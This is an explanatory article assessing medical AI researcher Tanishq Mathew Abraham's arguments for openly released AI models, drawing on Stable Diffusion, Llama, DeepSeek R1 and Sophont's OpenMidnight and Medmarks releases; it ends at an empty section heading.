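# Tanishq Mathew Abraham's case for open-source and open-weight AI models

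## Abraham's career and what "open" means for an AI model

Tanishq Mathew Abraham is a medical AI researcher who argues that developers should release AI models openly, so that others can run, study and adapt them. He founded MedARC, an online community for open medical AI research, and worked as a research director at Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Since 2025 he has run Sophont, a start-up that builds open models for medicine.

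What he is asking for depends on what an open release contains, and the word "open" covers releases that differ a good deal.

### Degrees of openness

The developer of an AI model can publish or withhold each of its components separately. The weights are the numbers that the model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. The code consists of a fairly short program that runs the finished model and a larger body of software that trains it. The data are the text, images or scans from which the model learned. The training recipe describes what data the developer filtered out, how it mixed the rest, which settings it chose and in what order it ran the training stages. A licence sets out what other people may legally do with the components they receive.

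| Degree | Weights | Code | Data and recipe | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Terms of service for an app or programming interface |
| Open-weight | Public | Code to run the model; training code often withheld | Often withheld, or public only in part | Anything from almost no conditions to a list of banned uses |
| Open-source | Public | Public, for both training and running | Recipe public; data public or closely described | Anyone may use, study, change and share the model |

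With a closed model, an outsider can send inputs and read outputs, which is enough to use the model and score it on a test. Some developers also sell fine-tuning (further training on new data to adapt a model to a task) on their own servers. But every query passes through the developer, which can change or retire the model at any time, so a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment a year later may find that the model is gone.

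Public weights remove that dependence. A hospital with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company, and it can keep the same version indefinitely. Researchers can fine-tune the model, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or examine its internal calculations.

However, they cannot rebuild it. The models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are a well-known example. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, judged them "at best 'open weights'" because the company had withheld crucial parts of the training process, the pre-training data (the bulk text from which a model first learns language) and the instruction-tuning data (the examples that teach it to follow requests). The Algorithmic Bridge's *Debunking 10 Popular Myths About DeepSeek* explains that outsiders cannot retrain the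 models from scratch because they do not know where the data came from, how DeepSeek processed them or what artificial data it added. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a test's questions were already in the training data, which is a problem if the test is a medical exam.

An open-source release closes most of that gap. Outsiders can look for errors in the data or for groups of patients missing from it, and they can change one ingredient and train again to see what difference it makes. Reproducibility, the ability of outsiders to repeat a result from what its authors have published, also becomes realistic at this degree of openness, though outsiders still have to pay for the computing. EPFL (2026), the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, launched MeditronFO, a group of medical language models that it describes as the first fully open ones in the field.

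The best-known formal standard comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the most widely accepted definition of open-source software. Under version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without modifications. So that people can exercise these four freedoms, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

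The data requirement was a compromise, and it matters more in medicine than in most fields. A developer must describe all the training data, including any it cannot share, explain how it selected, labelled and filtered the data, and list where others can obtain the parts that are public or for sale. It does not have to release the data itself. A model trained on confidential hospital records can therefore qualify, even though no outsider could repeat its training exactly. Critics objected that this stretches the term "open source" too far.

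The definition is stricter than everyday usage in another respect. It requires that a model be usable for any purpose, and the licence of the first public version of Stable Diffusion barred a list of uses, including interpreting medical results. News outlets nevertheless call the series open-source, as SiliconANGLE's *Three of Stable Diffusion’s original developers reportedly leave Stability AI* (2024) does.

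Abraham uses the term in this everyday way. Like many people in the field, he calls a model "open source" if its weights are public, whether or not the data are. Similarly, in mid-2026 the homepage of his company, Sophont, offered "Open weights" near the top and referred to "our open-source models" further down. The difference matters because his arguments do not all require the same degree of openness. A hospital can run a model in-house with only the weights, but anyone who wants to reproduce it needs the code, the recipe and either the data or a good substitute.

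### From the doctorate to Stability AI

Abraham defended his doctorate in biomedical engineering at the University of California, Davis, on 12 May 2023, according to his post reproduced in American Kahani's *Meet Tanishq Mathew Abraham, One of the Youngest to Receive a Doctorate*. He worked on pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue. Before a doctor looks at a sample, laboratory staff normally fix it in formalin, embed it in wax, slice it and stain it, which can take more than eight hours. Abraham trained models to turn microscope images of fresh, unprocessed tissue into images that resemble the stained slides doctors are used to reading.

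The work was small in scale. In *The Virtual Biopsy Revolution with Dr. Tanishq Mathew Abraham*, a June 2023 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he confirmed that one of these studies had used 2,358 small image tiles from the new microscope and 1,737 from stained slides, all from a few rats and a few patients. Each model trained in a few hours on a single graphics chip. Only one of the human images showed healthy tissue, and he said the method would need far more specimens and a clinical trial before anyone could use it in surgery. The main lesson he drew from his doctorate was that high-quality data is important.

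Abraham launched MedARC, short for Medical AI Research Center, in February 2023, while still a doctoral student. It set out to build foundation models for medicine, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The American Bazaar's *Medical AI Research Center (MedARC) is focused on an open, and collaborative approach* quotes an early version of his case, that an open research community would help "to fully explore the potential of AI for clinical applications". The article also lists his earlier contributions to open-source projects, including the image generator DALL-E mini and the software library fastai.

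Stability AI was MedARC's main partner from the start and supplied computing, money and expertise. Abraham also worked part-time for the company, which had given him a fellowship for his doctoral research. The partnership provided computing on a scale that few doctoral students have. MedARC offered a simplified application for short projects that needed only "minimal resources", which it defined as fewer than 50 graphics chips.

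Abraham agreed with his interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution that Stability received nothing exclusive in return for its support, and said that the company supported many academic projects on the same terms. He saw a possible indirect benefit, since medical research sometimes yields tools useful elsewhere. One of his examples was the U-Net, a network design that began as a way to outline cells in microscope images and later became a standard component of image generators. Another was CLIP, OpenAI's system for matching pictures with text, which he traced to earlier work at Stanford on radiology reports.

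Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, gave a more commercial reason for building open models. Stringer's *Stability AI CEO resigns because you’re "not going to beat centralized AI with more centralized AI"* reproduces a Reddit comment in which Mostaque wrote that "all regulated industries" would need open models, and that custom models and consulting were "very reasonable business models" around them. Medicine is heavily regulated, so MedARC's projects could have served as a demonstration for the kind of customer Mostaque wanted, although this is an inference from his general remarks.

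Abraham joined Stability AI full-time as a research director in August 2023, according to the company's *Celebrating One Year of MedARC*, and continued to lead MedARC. He listed both roles on his GitHub page. Stability paid his salary and MedARC's computing bills, and its reputation rested on models that anyone could download. An employee in his position had little to gain from arguing against openness, though this doesn't show that he held his views for the money.

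The arrangement also made MedARC vulnerable to trouble at a single company. Stability had raised more than $100 million since its launch in 2019, and early in 2024 Mostaque was still writing that it hoped to be cash-flow positive that year. He resigned in March, after what Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*, describe as an investor revolt and an exodus of staff. Days earlier, SiliconANGLE had relayed reports that three of Stable Diffusion's original developers had left. These events are thin evidence against giving models away, since Inflection AI, a start-up with closed models and about $1.5 billion of investment, announced upheavals of its own in the same week.

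### MedARC and Sophont

Openness has a different kind of value for the organiser of a volunteer community, because it is a large part of what the community can offer. MedARC states in its principles that models and datasets "will be open sourced whenever possible", subject to privacy and legal concerns, and that it aims to publish all its results. Its work took place mainly on a public Discord server, where anyone could follow a project and join in. Abraham said he had taken the idea from groups such as EleutherAI, which had built language models in the same way. Volunteers on such a project can show the results to others and put their names on the papers. A closed project would most likely have to pay them wages instead.

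The qualification "whenever possible" matters in practice. When MedARC moved into clinical language models around the start of 2024, Stability's anniversary post said the team planned to share weights, methodology and results. That list left out datasets, which had been part of the general plan at the launch a year earlier. The omission is understandable because clinical notes are highly sensitive. As worded, the promise for those models covered more than open weights but did not include open data.

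Abraham had left Stability AI by early 2025, when he restarted his blog. One of his first essays there addressed misconceptions about DeepSeek and reached readers well outside medicine. A Tencent Technology article that Coinlive reposted cites his explanation of DeepSeek's technical innovations and calls him the former research director of Stability AI. He no longer had an employer with open models to promote, though he would soon have his own company.

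He founded Sophont in 2025 with Paul Scotti, a neuroscientist whose career shows how an open community can benefit the person who runs it. Scotti was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton when he led MedARC's first neuroscience project, which used scans of brain activity to reconstruct the images a person was looking at. He later became head of neuroscience AI at Stability and is now Sophont's chief technology officer.

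In September 2025 Sophont announced $9.22 million in early funding. Pulse 2.0's *Sophont*, a news report on the round, called this well above the $1 million to $4 million typical for young healthcare AI companies. The company planned to hire more researchers, speed up model development and run pilot programmes with hospitals, health-technology companies and drug makers. It aims to build a multimodal model, which takes in several kinds of data at once, such as scans, tissue slides and clinical notes. Abraham said of existing medical AI that "each model sees one part, but none sees the whole patient". The Information Bottleneck's *Medical Foundation Models* (2026), a podcast episode with him, introduced Sophont as an attempt to build something like an OpenAI or Anthropic for healthcare. The comparison fits Sophont's ambition better than its method, since both companies earn their money mainly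 from closed models.

Abraham calls open science a competitive edge. Sophont gives away models and intends to sell products that it builds on them with drug companies, hospitals and makers of medical technology. The free models bring the company attention, outside testing and contributors, many of whom come from MedARC. By mid-2026 MedARC had more than 4,000 members and had become, according to its website, Sophont's "open science research collective". Sophont oversees the funding, infrastructure and commercial partnerships, while volunteers get free computing, the chance of co-authorship and the freedom to publish. The exchange may well suit both sides, but the volunteers' unpaid work now also benefits a company with shareholders. Sophont's first commercial product was still in development in mid-2026, so whether open science will earn the company money is still unknown.

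Sophont's investors include people from both open and closed AI companies. MedBound Times' *Sophont, Founded by 22-Year-Old Innovator, Raises $9.22M Seed Round to Transform Healthcare* names Kindred Ventures as the lead investor. The individual backers it lists include Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and Jeff Dean and Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, whose best models are closed.

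Abraham's dated statements show no change of view between the launch of MedARC and the Sophont homepage of mid-2026, which invites partners to "build the open future of medicine". His role did change. At Stability, other people decided whether to release the company's main models and bore the cost of doing so. At Sophont he is chief executive, and if one of its models proves valuable, he and his investors could earn more by keeping the weights private.

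## His arguments from Stable Diffusion, Llama and DeepSeek

Abraham's case for open release rests on three arguments. First, it speeds up science, because researchers get further by adapting an existing model than by training one from scratch, and most serious adaptation requires the weights. Second, it widens access. Few universities or hospitals can afford to train a large model, but many more can afford to run one, so publication gives them a model they could otherwise only rent. Third, it improves independent testing. A claim about a model is more credible once people with no stake in it have tested it, and they can do so far more thoroughly if they have the model themselves.

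Only the science argument is close to what Abraham himself said, when he made the case for MedARC at its launch. The arguments about access and checking are inferences from his practice. MedARC gives volunteers free computing, which fits the access argument, and it aims to publish all its results, which fits the argument about checking. Stable Diffusion, Meta's Llama language models and DeepSeek's R1 are each a test of at least one of the three arguments.

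### A chest X-ray generator made from Stable Diffusion

Abraham's own publications directly support the science argument. In November 2022, *RoentGen* (Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues) adapted Stable Diffusion to produce chest X-rays from written descriptions. Abraham, then at the University of California, Davis, and Stability AI, was one of ten authors, eight of them at Stanford. The work later appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *A vision–language foundation model for the generation of realistic chest X-ray images* (Bluethgen, Chambon and colleagues, 2024).

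The team wanted more training data. Medical images with expert labels are scarce because labelling takes a specialist's time, and realistic artificial images might fill some of the gap. But general image generators are trained mostly on everyday pictures and captions. According to MedARC's project page, *Fine tuning Stable Diffusion for Chest X ray Generation*, the team adapted the model because medical images and the language of radiology differ fundamentally from that material.

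In Stable Diffusion, an autoencoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers and can expand the grid back into an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. A U-Net starts from a grid of random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the encoded prompt.

To teach the model X-rays, the researchers took an X-ray and the radiologist's summary of it, compressed the X-ray and added random noise N to the grid. The U-Net then had to predict that noise from the noisy grid and the summary. Writing N̂ for its prediction, the error on a grid of height h and width w was

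L = (1 / (h × w)) × Σ (N̂ − N)²

and each training step changed the weights slightly to make L smaller. After enough steps, the model could start from pure noise and a phrase such as "right pleural effusion" (fluid around the right lung) and arrive at a plausible X-ray.

Chambon and colleagues downloaded the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from Hugging Face. They left the autoencoder unchanged, because earlier work had found that it handled X-rays well enough, and experimented with the U-Net and the text encoder. They tried training the U-Net with the text encoder frozen, training both together, replacing the text encoder with one already trained on medical language, and resetting the U-Net to random values so that it learned from scratch. Training the U-Net and the original text encoder together gave the most faithful images. They also switched off the safety filter, which kept raising false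 alarms over medical prompts.

The data came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays with their reports from a Boston hospital. After filtering, the larger of the two training sets held 175,622 images. Although the weights were free, the research still required a lot of hardware. The team had 64 Nvidia A100 chips, which is above MedARC's limit for small projects, and a run of 60,000 training steps took about a day.

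A program that classified X-rays improved by 5% when it trained on real and artificial images together, and by 3% when it trained on a larger set of artificial images alone. These gains are useful but modest, and they come from a single hospital's data. One of the illustrations also shows hand-picked sample images, the best of four for each prompt.

The team probably couldn't have run its experiments through an interface to a closed model. A commercial fine-tuning service could have accepted its pairs of X-rays and reports, but such services don't normally let a customer swap the text encoder, freeze one component while training another or remove the safety filter, as the team did. Lighter customisation also gave worse results. As a baseline the team used DreamBooth, a method that retrains the U-Net on a handful of examples. On a score where lower means closer to real X-rays, it cut the distance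 from 47.7 for unmodified Stable Diffusion to 19.5, but its images were also more alike, with a similarity score of 0.28 against 0.09, which makes them less useful as training data.

Other groups had already generated chest X-rays with an older type of model, usually for one disease at a time, so the research might still have been possible without Stable Diffusion's weights. The weights gave this team a head start and full control over the model. Open weights, working code and an open medical dataset were enough for the project, because the team did not have to rebuild Stable Diffusion and so did not need its original training data.

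### Reconstructing images from brain scans

*MindEye2* (2024), which Abraham also co-authored, is a second and clearer example of the point about interfaces. It uses functional MRI, a scan that tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at. Its generator is a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion XL, a later and larger model in the series.

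The researchers first train a model on scans of several people, then fine-tune it on as little as one hour of scans from someone new. The model translates brain activity into the numerical code that OpenAI's matching system CLIP would assign to the picture, and the adapted generator turns that code into an image. The reconstructions were about as good as those of previous methods that had needed far more data from each person. With the full training data, *MindEye2* set new records.

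An ordinary image service takes a written prompt, or sometimes a picture. The input here came from brain scans, so the researchers had to change what the generator accepts, which required access to its weights. However, the saving in scanner time came mostly from pooling data across people, so open weights account for only part of it. The method also has limits that openness would not remove. It works only on photographs of ordinary scenes, and a person can defeat it by moving slightly or thinking about something else.

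Both papers show that researchers can use public weights in areas their developer did not plan for, but they can't show how often this happens. Abraham worked for the company behind the weights, and two successful projects don't show how many others failed.

### Llama, R1 and the price of hardware

The access argument depends on people being able to run the models they download. For Llama, that became realistic in March 2023, when the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp. His software stores each weight in four bits, which shrinks a model enough to fit on a MacBook but makes it somewhat less accurate. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, ran the 7-billion-weight version of Llama on his laptop one night and the 13-billion version the next morning, and called it the language models' "Stable Diffusion moment".

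The memory these models need explains both his excitement and the objection to it. At four bits each, 13 billion weights take up about 6.5 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. R1 has 671 billion weights and would need more than 330 gigabytes at the same compression. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion and would need about 1,400 gigabytes. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks at a time, which saves computation, but the machine must still keep all of them in memory. Few hospitals own such hardware, and the right to download the model is almost useless to those that don't.

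DeepSeek also released smaller models alongside R1, made by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. Willison lists six from January 2025, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. DeepSeek built four on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two on Llama, so it benefited from other companies' open weights. This supports the science argument more strongly than the access argument, because someone who can afford to run only a small model gets a less capable model than R1.

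The other answer is that people can rent the hardware without depending on the developer. Anyone with enough chips may host an open-weight model and sell access to it, so hosts compete on price. This makes the model cheaper, though not free. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that every response costs the provider money in computing, whether the model is open or closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. By its figures for September 2026, the best open model scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price. It also describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone.

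Mozilla campaigns for openness, so its examples predictably favor it, but its argument is sound within limits. A clinic with a narrow task and a small model gains real independence. One that needs the strongest model will probably still depend on another company to run it, though it can choose which company. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of announcing K3 because it ran out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. It planned to publish the weights later that month, which would let other companies serve the customers it could not.

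### The DeepSeek essay

Abraham's longest known contribution to the argument over DeepSeek is his blog essay *Debunking DeepSeek Delusions*. A forum member had linked to it by about mid-February 2025, in the thread *DeepSeek and other Chinese models news and discussions*. Abraham was writing when investors were nervous about R1, which DeepSeek had released in January. On January 27, shares of the chip companies Nvidia and ASML fell because investors suspected that AI might need less hardware than they had assumed.

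The explanation of DeepSeek's innovations that Tencent Technology took from the essay is a defence of DeepSeek's engineers but not of open release. A company can train a model efficiently or wastefully whether or not it releases the model.

Much of the debate in those weeks falls on the engineering side of that line, including the dispute over the claim that DeepSeek had spent only about $6 million. Gavin Baker, an investor quoted by Fortune (2025), called that figure wildly misleading as a price for R1, because DeepSeek had written in its own technical paper that the figure excluded earlier research and trial experiments. Baker was right that the figure was never the cost of developing such a model from nothing, so it was not comparable to an American company's total budget.

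The fear about Nvidia had not come true a year later, according to The Washington Post's *Nvidia’s rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later* (2026), although the article also found a growing place for chips from other makers. Cheaper training did not reduce demand for chips as sellers of the stock had expected. This is a finding about the economics of efficiency, and it would have been the same if DeepSeek had kept R1 to itself.

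Because DeepSeek released R1's weights, outsiders could measure how well the model performed and what it cost to run, but not what it had cost to train or what data it had learned from. Baker accepted that R1 answered faster and more cheaply than OpenAI's o1, but rejected the claimed training cost. Another sceptic in the *Fortune* article said he put little trust in what Chinese companies were saying. He could have had someone run the model to check its performance, but he had only the company's word on training costs.

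### Rebuilding R1

DeepSeek's R1 shows the main weakness in the checking argument when it relies on open weights alone. The model came with a permissive licence and a technical paper but, as Blankvoort and Dingemanse pointed out, without everything needed to rebuild it. Outsiders could test the finished model as much as they liked and still not know why it worked, or whether the same method would give someone else the same result.

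Leandro von Werra, head of research at Hugging Face, and several colleagues launched Open-R1, a project to duplicate R1 and publish every component, including the training data. They were motivated by DeepSeek's "black box" approach to release, according to a news report that a user reposted in the forum thread *Is anyone actually surprised by this?*

If Open-R1 matched R1's scores with its own data, that would prove the published method sound, which is most of what a scientist wants from a replication. But researchers still wouldn't know what was in DeepSeek's data, which could include test questions or copied material that left no trace in the replication.

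The best defense of open weights is that they allowed Open-R1 to start, because its engineers had a working model to study and compare against, which they would not have had with o1. That is fair, but it shows only that open weights make reconstruction faster, and outsiders still have to do the work. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. If Abraham's practice at MedARC implies that others should be able to check results from start to finish, then R1 and most of the models that people call open source do not meet that standard.

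### Ball's objection about investment

In July 2026, after the announcement of K3, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued on X that open weights make it less likely that anyone will pay for the next model, and called such models "inherently decelerationist". This is a different objection to Abraham's science argument, which assumes that there will be good models to adapt.

According to cloudmagazin (2026), he distinguishes between adoption, or how quickly capable AI reaches many people, and development, or how quickly the best models improve. He thinks open models do about as much for adoption as closed ones. For development, each new generation costs billions to train, and investors pay because they expect the leader to earn the money back. If a free competitor soon matches every leading model, the lead stops being worth much and investors stay away.

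Ball works for a company that would lose revenue to open models, but the mechanism he describes is plausible. The most useful reply comes from Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the non-profit Ai2. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he begins by agreeing with Ball that strong open models cut the profits closed developers can reinvest and lower investors' estimates of what those developers will eventually be worth. Lambert expects this to slow progress towards the most powerful systems, but not to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

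He disagrees with Ball about adoption and about whether a slowdown is bad. Open models lower the price of a given level of ability and let businesses build their own specialised systems. Building these systems takes a long time, so he expects open models to spread slowly at first and perhaps further in the end. He also thinks slower progress at the frontier would give society more time to solve hard problems, and that no single company should control the technology.

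The DeepSeek episode is a rough test of Ball's mechanism. R1 was a strong free competitor to the best American models and it frightened investors, yet the chip boom continued. One case cannot settle the question, because investment might have grown even faster without R1. The pressure is also stronger now, since Lambert puts K3 only three to five months behind the leading closed models, while people had previously debated a gap of six to nine months.

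Lambert also gives an example of openness speeding up progress at the frontier. K3, one of the strongest models in the world, uses a more efficient way of handling long inputs. He traces the idea through published research, much of it academic, to late 2024, less than two years before K3 used it. But the researchers could have shared their ideas in papers without releasing any weights, so the example is a good argument for open science in Abraham's broad sense and a weaker one for open weights.

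For medical research of the kind Abraham does, a somewhat slower frontier may not matter much. The X-ray generator was built on an existing general image model, and the researchers needed a model whose components they could examine and change more than they needed the best one available. But they also relied on Stability AI having paid for that model, and the company's later troubles are at least consistent with Ball's argument. Public funding is one alternative, and Mozilla points to a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Lambert adds that the freedom to customise any open model may no longer be worth much if closed models get too far ahead in general ability.

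## Open medical models as a test of his argument

The X-ray and brain-scan projects both used an image generator that someone else had paid to train. With Sophont, Abraham set out to supply open models for medicine himself, and he explained why in a 2025 blog post he called his Medical AI Manifesto. In spring 2026, Sophont's home page, titled *Multimodal foundation models for healthcare*, summarized the post's mission as building "open multimodal foundation models for healthcare".

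### The manifesto

Abraham objects that medical AI is split into narrow tools for tasks such as reading X-rays, reading tissue slides and summarising notes, although a doctor treating a patient has to put all of this information together. He wants a single model that takes in many kinds of patient data, and he wants it to be open for transparency and flexibility. These are separate proposals, since a company could build the combined model and keep it closed, while an open laboratory could keep releasing narrow tools. Evidence for one proposal therefore isn't automatically evidence for the other.

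He called the goal "a DeepSeek for medical AI". The post came out at most a few months after DeepSeek's R1 had shown that a model anyone could download might come close to the best closed ones, and he probably meant that he wanted the same to happen in medicine. DeepSeek is a demanding standard for performance but a rather modest one for openness, because it did not release its training data.

Sophont has added its own claims that openness attracts collaborators and earns the trust of regulators and patients. The claim about collaborators can be checked against the company's releases, but the claim about trust can't be checked yet, because Sophont had no commercial product by mid-2026 and its pathology model is not meant for treating patients.

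### OpenMidnight

That pathology model, OpenMidnight, came out in November 2025. It turns a small square of a tissue image into a list of 1,536 numbers that summarise what the square contains. Other researchers can then train a much simpler program on those numbers to detect tumours or grade a cancer, which takes far fewer labelled examples than starting from the raw image.

OpenMidnight replicates Midnight, a model made by the company Kaiko.AI. In April 2025 Kaiko.AI reported that Midnight, trained on only 12,000 slides, performed about as well as models trained on more than a million. Sophont's *How to Train a State-of-the-Art Pathology Foundation Model with $1.6k* describes how Abraham and five colleagues repeated the work with the same public collection, The Cancer Genome Atlas, whose slides cover 32 types of cancer.

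They began with the weights of DINOv2, a general vision model from Meta with 1.1 billion parameters, and continued training it on unlabelled images of tissue. The software cuts several large and small views from a square of tissue. A "student" network receives all the views, while a "teacher", a slowly updated copy of the student, receives only the large ones. The student learns to give the same output as the teacher, so it has to match a small fragment to the larger piece of tissue. It also learns to fill in hidden parts of the image. Random shifts in the colour of the stains keep the model from relying on how one laboratory dyes its slides.

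The training run took about 83 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, a sixteenth of the chip time Midnight needed. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that comes to roughly $1,600. Like DeepSeek's $6 million, the figure covers only one successful run. It leaves out salaries, failed experiments and what Meta spent on DINOv2.

Sophont tested the result on thirteen measures, each with a perfect score of 1. The table shows the overall average and the scores on four of the measures.

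| Model | Training slides | Average | Cancer spread in lymph nodes (Cam16, small) | Tumour detection from few examples (PCam, 10 shots) | Outlining cell nuclei (MoNuSAC) | Predicting gene activity (HEST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMidnight | 12,000 | 0.775 | 0.946 | 0.790 | 0.655 | 0.390 |
| Midnight, best version | 92,000 | 0.774 | 0.831 | 0.900 | 0.707 | 0.384 |
| UNI-2 | 350,000 | 0.773 | 0.868 | 0.887 | 0.644 | 0.414 |
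| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.766 | 0.865 | 0.851 | 0.676 | 0.398 |
| Midnight, small version | 12,000 | 0.760 | 0.850 | 0.791 | 0.663 | 0.395 |

OpenMidnight's lead of 0.001 is a tie, although Sophont calls the result state-of-the-art. The model comes first on only two of the thirteen measures, and most of its advantage comes from the lymph-node test. Without that test, its average falls to 0.761, behind the best Midnight at about 0.770 and UNI-2 at 0.765. It does badly with few labelled examples, and it trails the leaders at outlining nuclei, predicting gene activity and grading prostate cancer. Sophont also copied its rivals' scores from Kaiko's paper instead of running every model itself, so small differences may not mean much.

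Even so, a tie with models trained on up to 250 times as many slides is a good result for a public dataset. The Information Bottleneck's description of its episode with Abraham concludes that "data quality beats data quantity". The results better support the claim that quantity isn't decisive than the claim that quality is. Four models in Sophont's full comparison were trained on the same public collection of about 12,000 slides, and they average 0.717, 0.747, 0.760 and 0.775. Data quality cannot explain those differences, so design and training method probably do.

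The tests may partly explain why scale appears to matter so little. On one of them, an image set called MHIST, the original DINOv2 beat every pathology model in the table, though it was never trained on pathology slides. Sophont itself reports this result, and says that benchmark datasets are often low quality and that the most clinically relevant ones are private. A hospital choosing between these models would need to try them on its own slides.

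Because the weights are available, other people can run that kind of trial. *OpenPath*, which introduces a later model that also uses only public slides, compared how well seven models predict gene activity from liver-cancer tissue. The data came from Asan Medical Center in South Korea, and no public model had been trained on them. OpenMidnight came third with a correlation of 0.300, almost level with UNI-2 at 0.301, while Virchow2 scored 0.292. The OpenPath model came first at 0.323 in its own developers' test, but they had no obvious reason to favor OpenMidnight. This is better evidence than Sophont's own average, although it covers only one disease at one hospital.

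Sophont's comparison leaves out newer rivals trained on larger collections. Bioptimus trained H-optimus-1 on more than a million proprietary slides from over 800,000 patients. *End-to-end multimodal pathology foundation model with clinical dialogue* (Vorontsov, Shaikovski and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM2, which was trained on 2.3 million slides and 14 million question-and-answer pairs drawn from 700,000 pathology reports. PRISM2 is closer than OpenMidnight to the manifesto's first proposal because it combines images with clinical text.

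### Medmarks

Sophont's main release for clinical text is Medmarks, a set of tests for other developers' language models. The first version had 20 benchmarks and covered 46 models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) expanded it to 30 benchmarks and 61 models, some of which were run at several settings. Abraham is the last of the paper's 35 authors.

Nineteen of the benchmarks consist of tasks whose answers a program can check, such as exam questions and medical calculations. Other language models grade the rest, which are open-ended tasks such as answering a patient's question, writing up a consultation or questioning a simulated patient to reach a diagnosis. The team ranked models by a weighted average of how often each one beat the others.

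Closed models took the first five places on the checkable tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 0.663, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, xAI's Grok 4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored 0.624. The best open-weight model, China's GLM 4.7, was sixth with 0.620. On the open-ended tasks, GPT-5.2 led with 0.639 and GPT-5.1 was second. But the open-weight Baichuan M3, a Chinese model trained specifically for medicine, came third with 0.568, ahead of Claude and well ahead of Gemini.

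The open-ended ranking is less reliable. GPT-5 mini helped grade nearly all of those tasks, and OpenAI's models took first, second and fourth place. Warner and colleagues added a second grader to most tasks to reduce this kind of bias. On some, that grader was a Google model, and Gemini still finished eighth, so graders evidently don't always favour models from their own company.

Open models were also less economical. GLM 4.7 generated more than five times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) as GPT-5.2 to reach a slightly lower score, and the team estimated that it cost more per question than the cheapest closed models. The team hadn't fully optimised the software that ran the open models, so a specialist host might run them for less. For a hospital that would rent its computing anyway, the estimate weakens the claim that open models are cheaper, but it doesn't affect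 the advantage of keeping patient records in-house.

This ranking is more credible because an advocate of open models might have preferred a different one. Anyone can also repeat it, because the datasets are public and the code is free, whereas Stanford's comparable suite, MedHELM, relies largely on restricted data. However, developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose. Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks* acknowledges that many practical uses still need private evaluations. The closed models in the latest version date from 2025, so the order at the top is already old.

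Warner and colleagues compared a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that handles images with a text-only version of the same size, and the version that handles images did worse on medical text. This bears on the manifesto's first proposal because it suggests that combining kinds of data in one model can make it worse at some tasks. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and text-only tests could not measure any benefit from processing scans.

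### What Sophont publishes and what it keeps

| | Weights | Code | Data | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMidnight | Public, after registration and approval | Training and testing code public | Public slides, with a ready-cut copy online | Apache 2.0 licence; intended for research |
| Medmarks | None, since it is a test suite | Public | Public datasets from other groups | MIT licence for the code; terms for the datasets vary |
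| Commercial products | Not yet released | Not yet released | Not yet released | In development with drug companies, hospitals and makers of medical technology |

OpenMidnight is far more open than anything DeepSeek has released. Its code repository, MedARC's *OpenMidnight*, contains the settings for the full training run and for a shorter one that finishes on a single chip in under a day. It also documents problems that can't be seen in the finished model. Sophont's training collapsed when it used Kaiko's published learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, and the results got worse when training ran too long. Repeating the run exactly would require downloading about 12 terabytes of slides, but a university group could do it.

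According to Sophont's *OpenMidnight*, the model's download page, users who want the weights must register with an institutional email address, attest that what they have said about their affiliation and research use is correct, and wait for approval. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone who has the files use them for almost any purpose, so the restriction applies to getting them from Sophont. An unaffiliated programmer could join MedARC and work on the next version, yet might not get approval to download this one. The barrier is small, but under the Open Source Initiative's definition, people should not have to ask permission.

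Joining MedARC is easier. Newcomers to the pathology project introduce themselves in its Discord channel and can then contribute code or ideas. MedARC's participants include clinicians, academics, students and hobbyists. On the Medmarks paper, 28 of the 35 authors list MedARC as their only affiliation and just four list Sophont, which is fair evidence for the company's claim that openness attracts collaborators. OpenMidnight drew a smaller group, with six authors on the report and four contributors to the code.

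Sophont has mostly kept the manifesto's promise of openness but has made less progress on the combined model. OpenMidnight reads tissue slides, the company's brain-scan research is a separate project, and Medmarks tests models on text, so Abraham's complaint that each model covers only one part of the patient still applies to his own releases. In September 2025 Pulse 2.0 reported that Sophont planned to offer access to its foundation models through a programming interface later that year, so that drug and technology companies could fine-tune them. A company can sell such access to a model whose weights are public, as other hosts of open models do. But everything Sophont has given away so far was cheap to make or had no weights to withhold, so a model that customers would pay for will be a harder test of its willingness to publish.

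### Patient data that nobody can share

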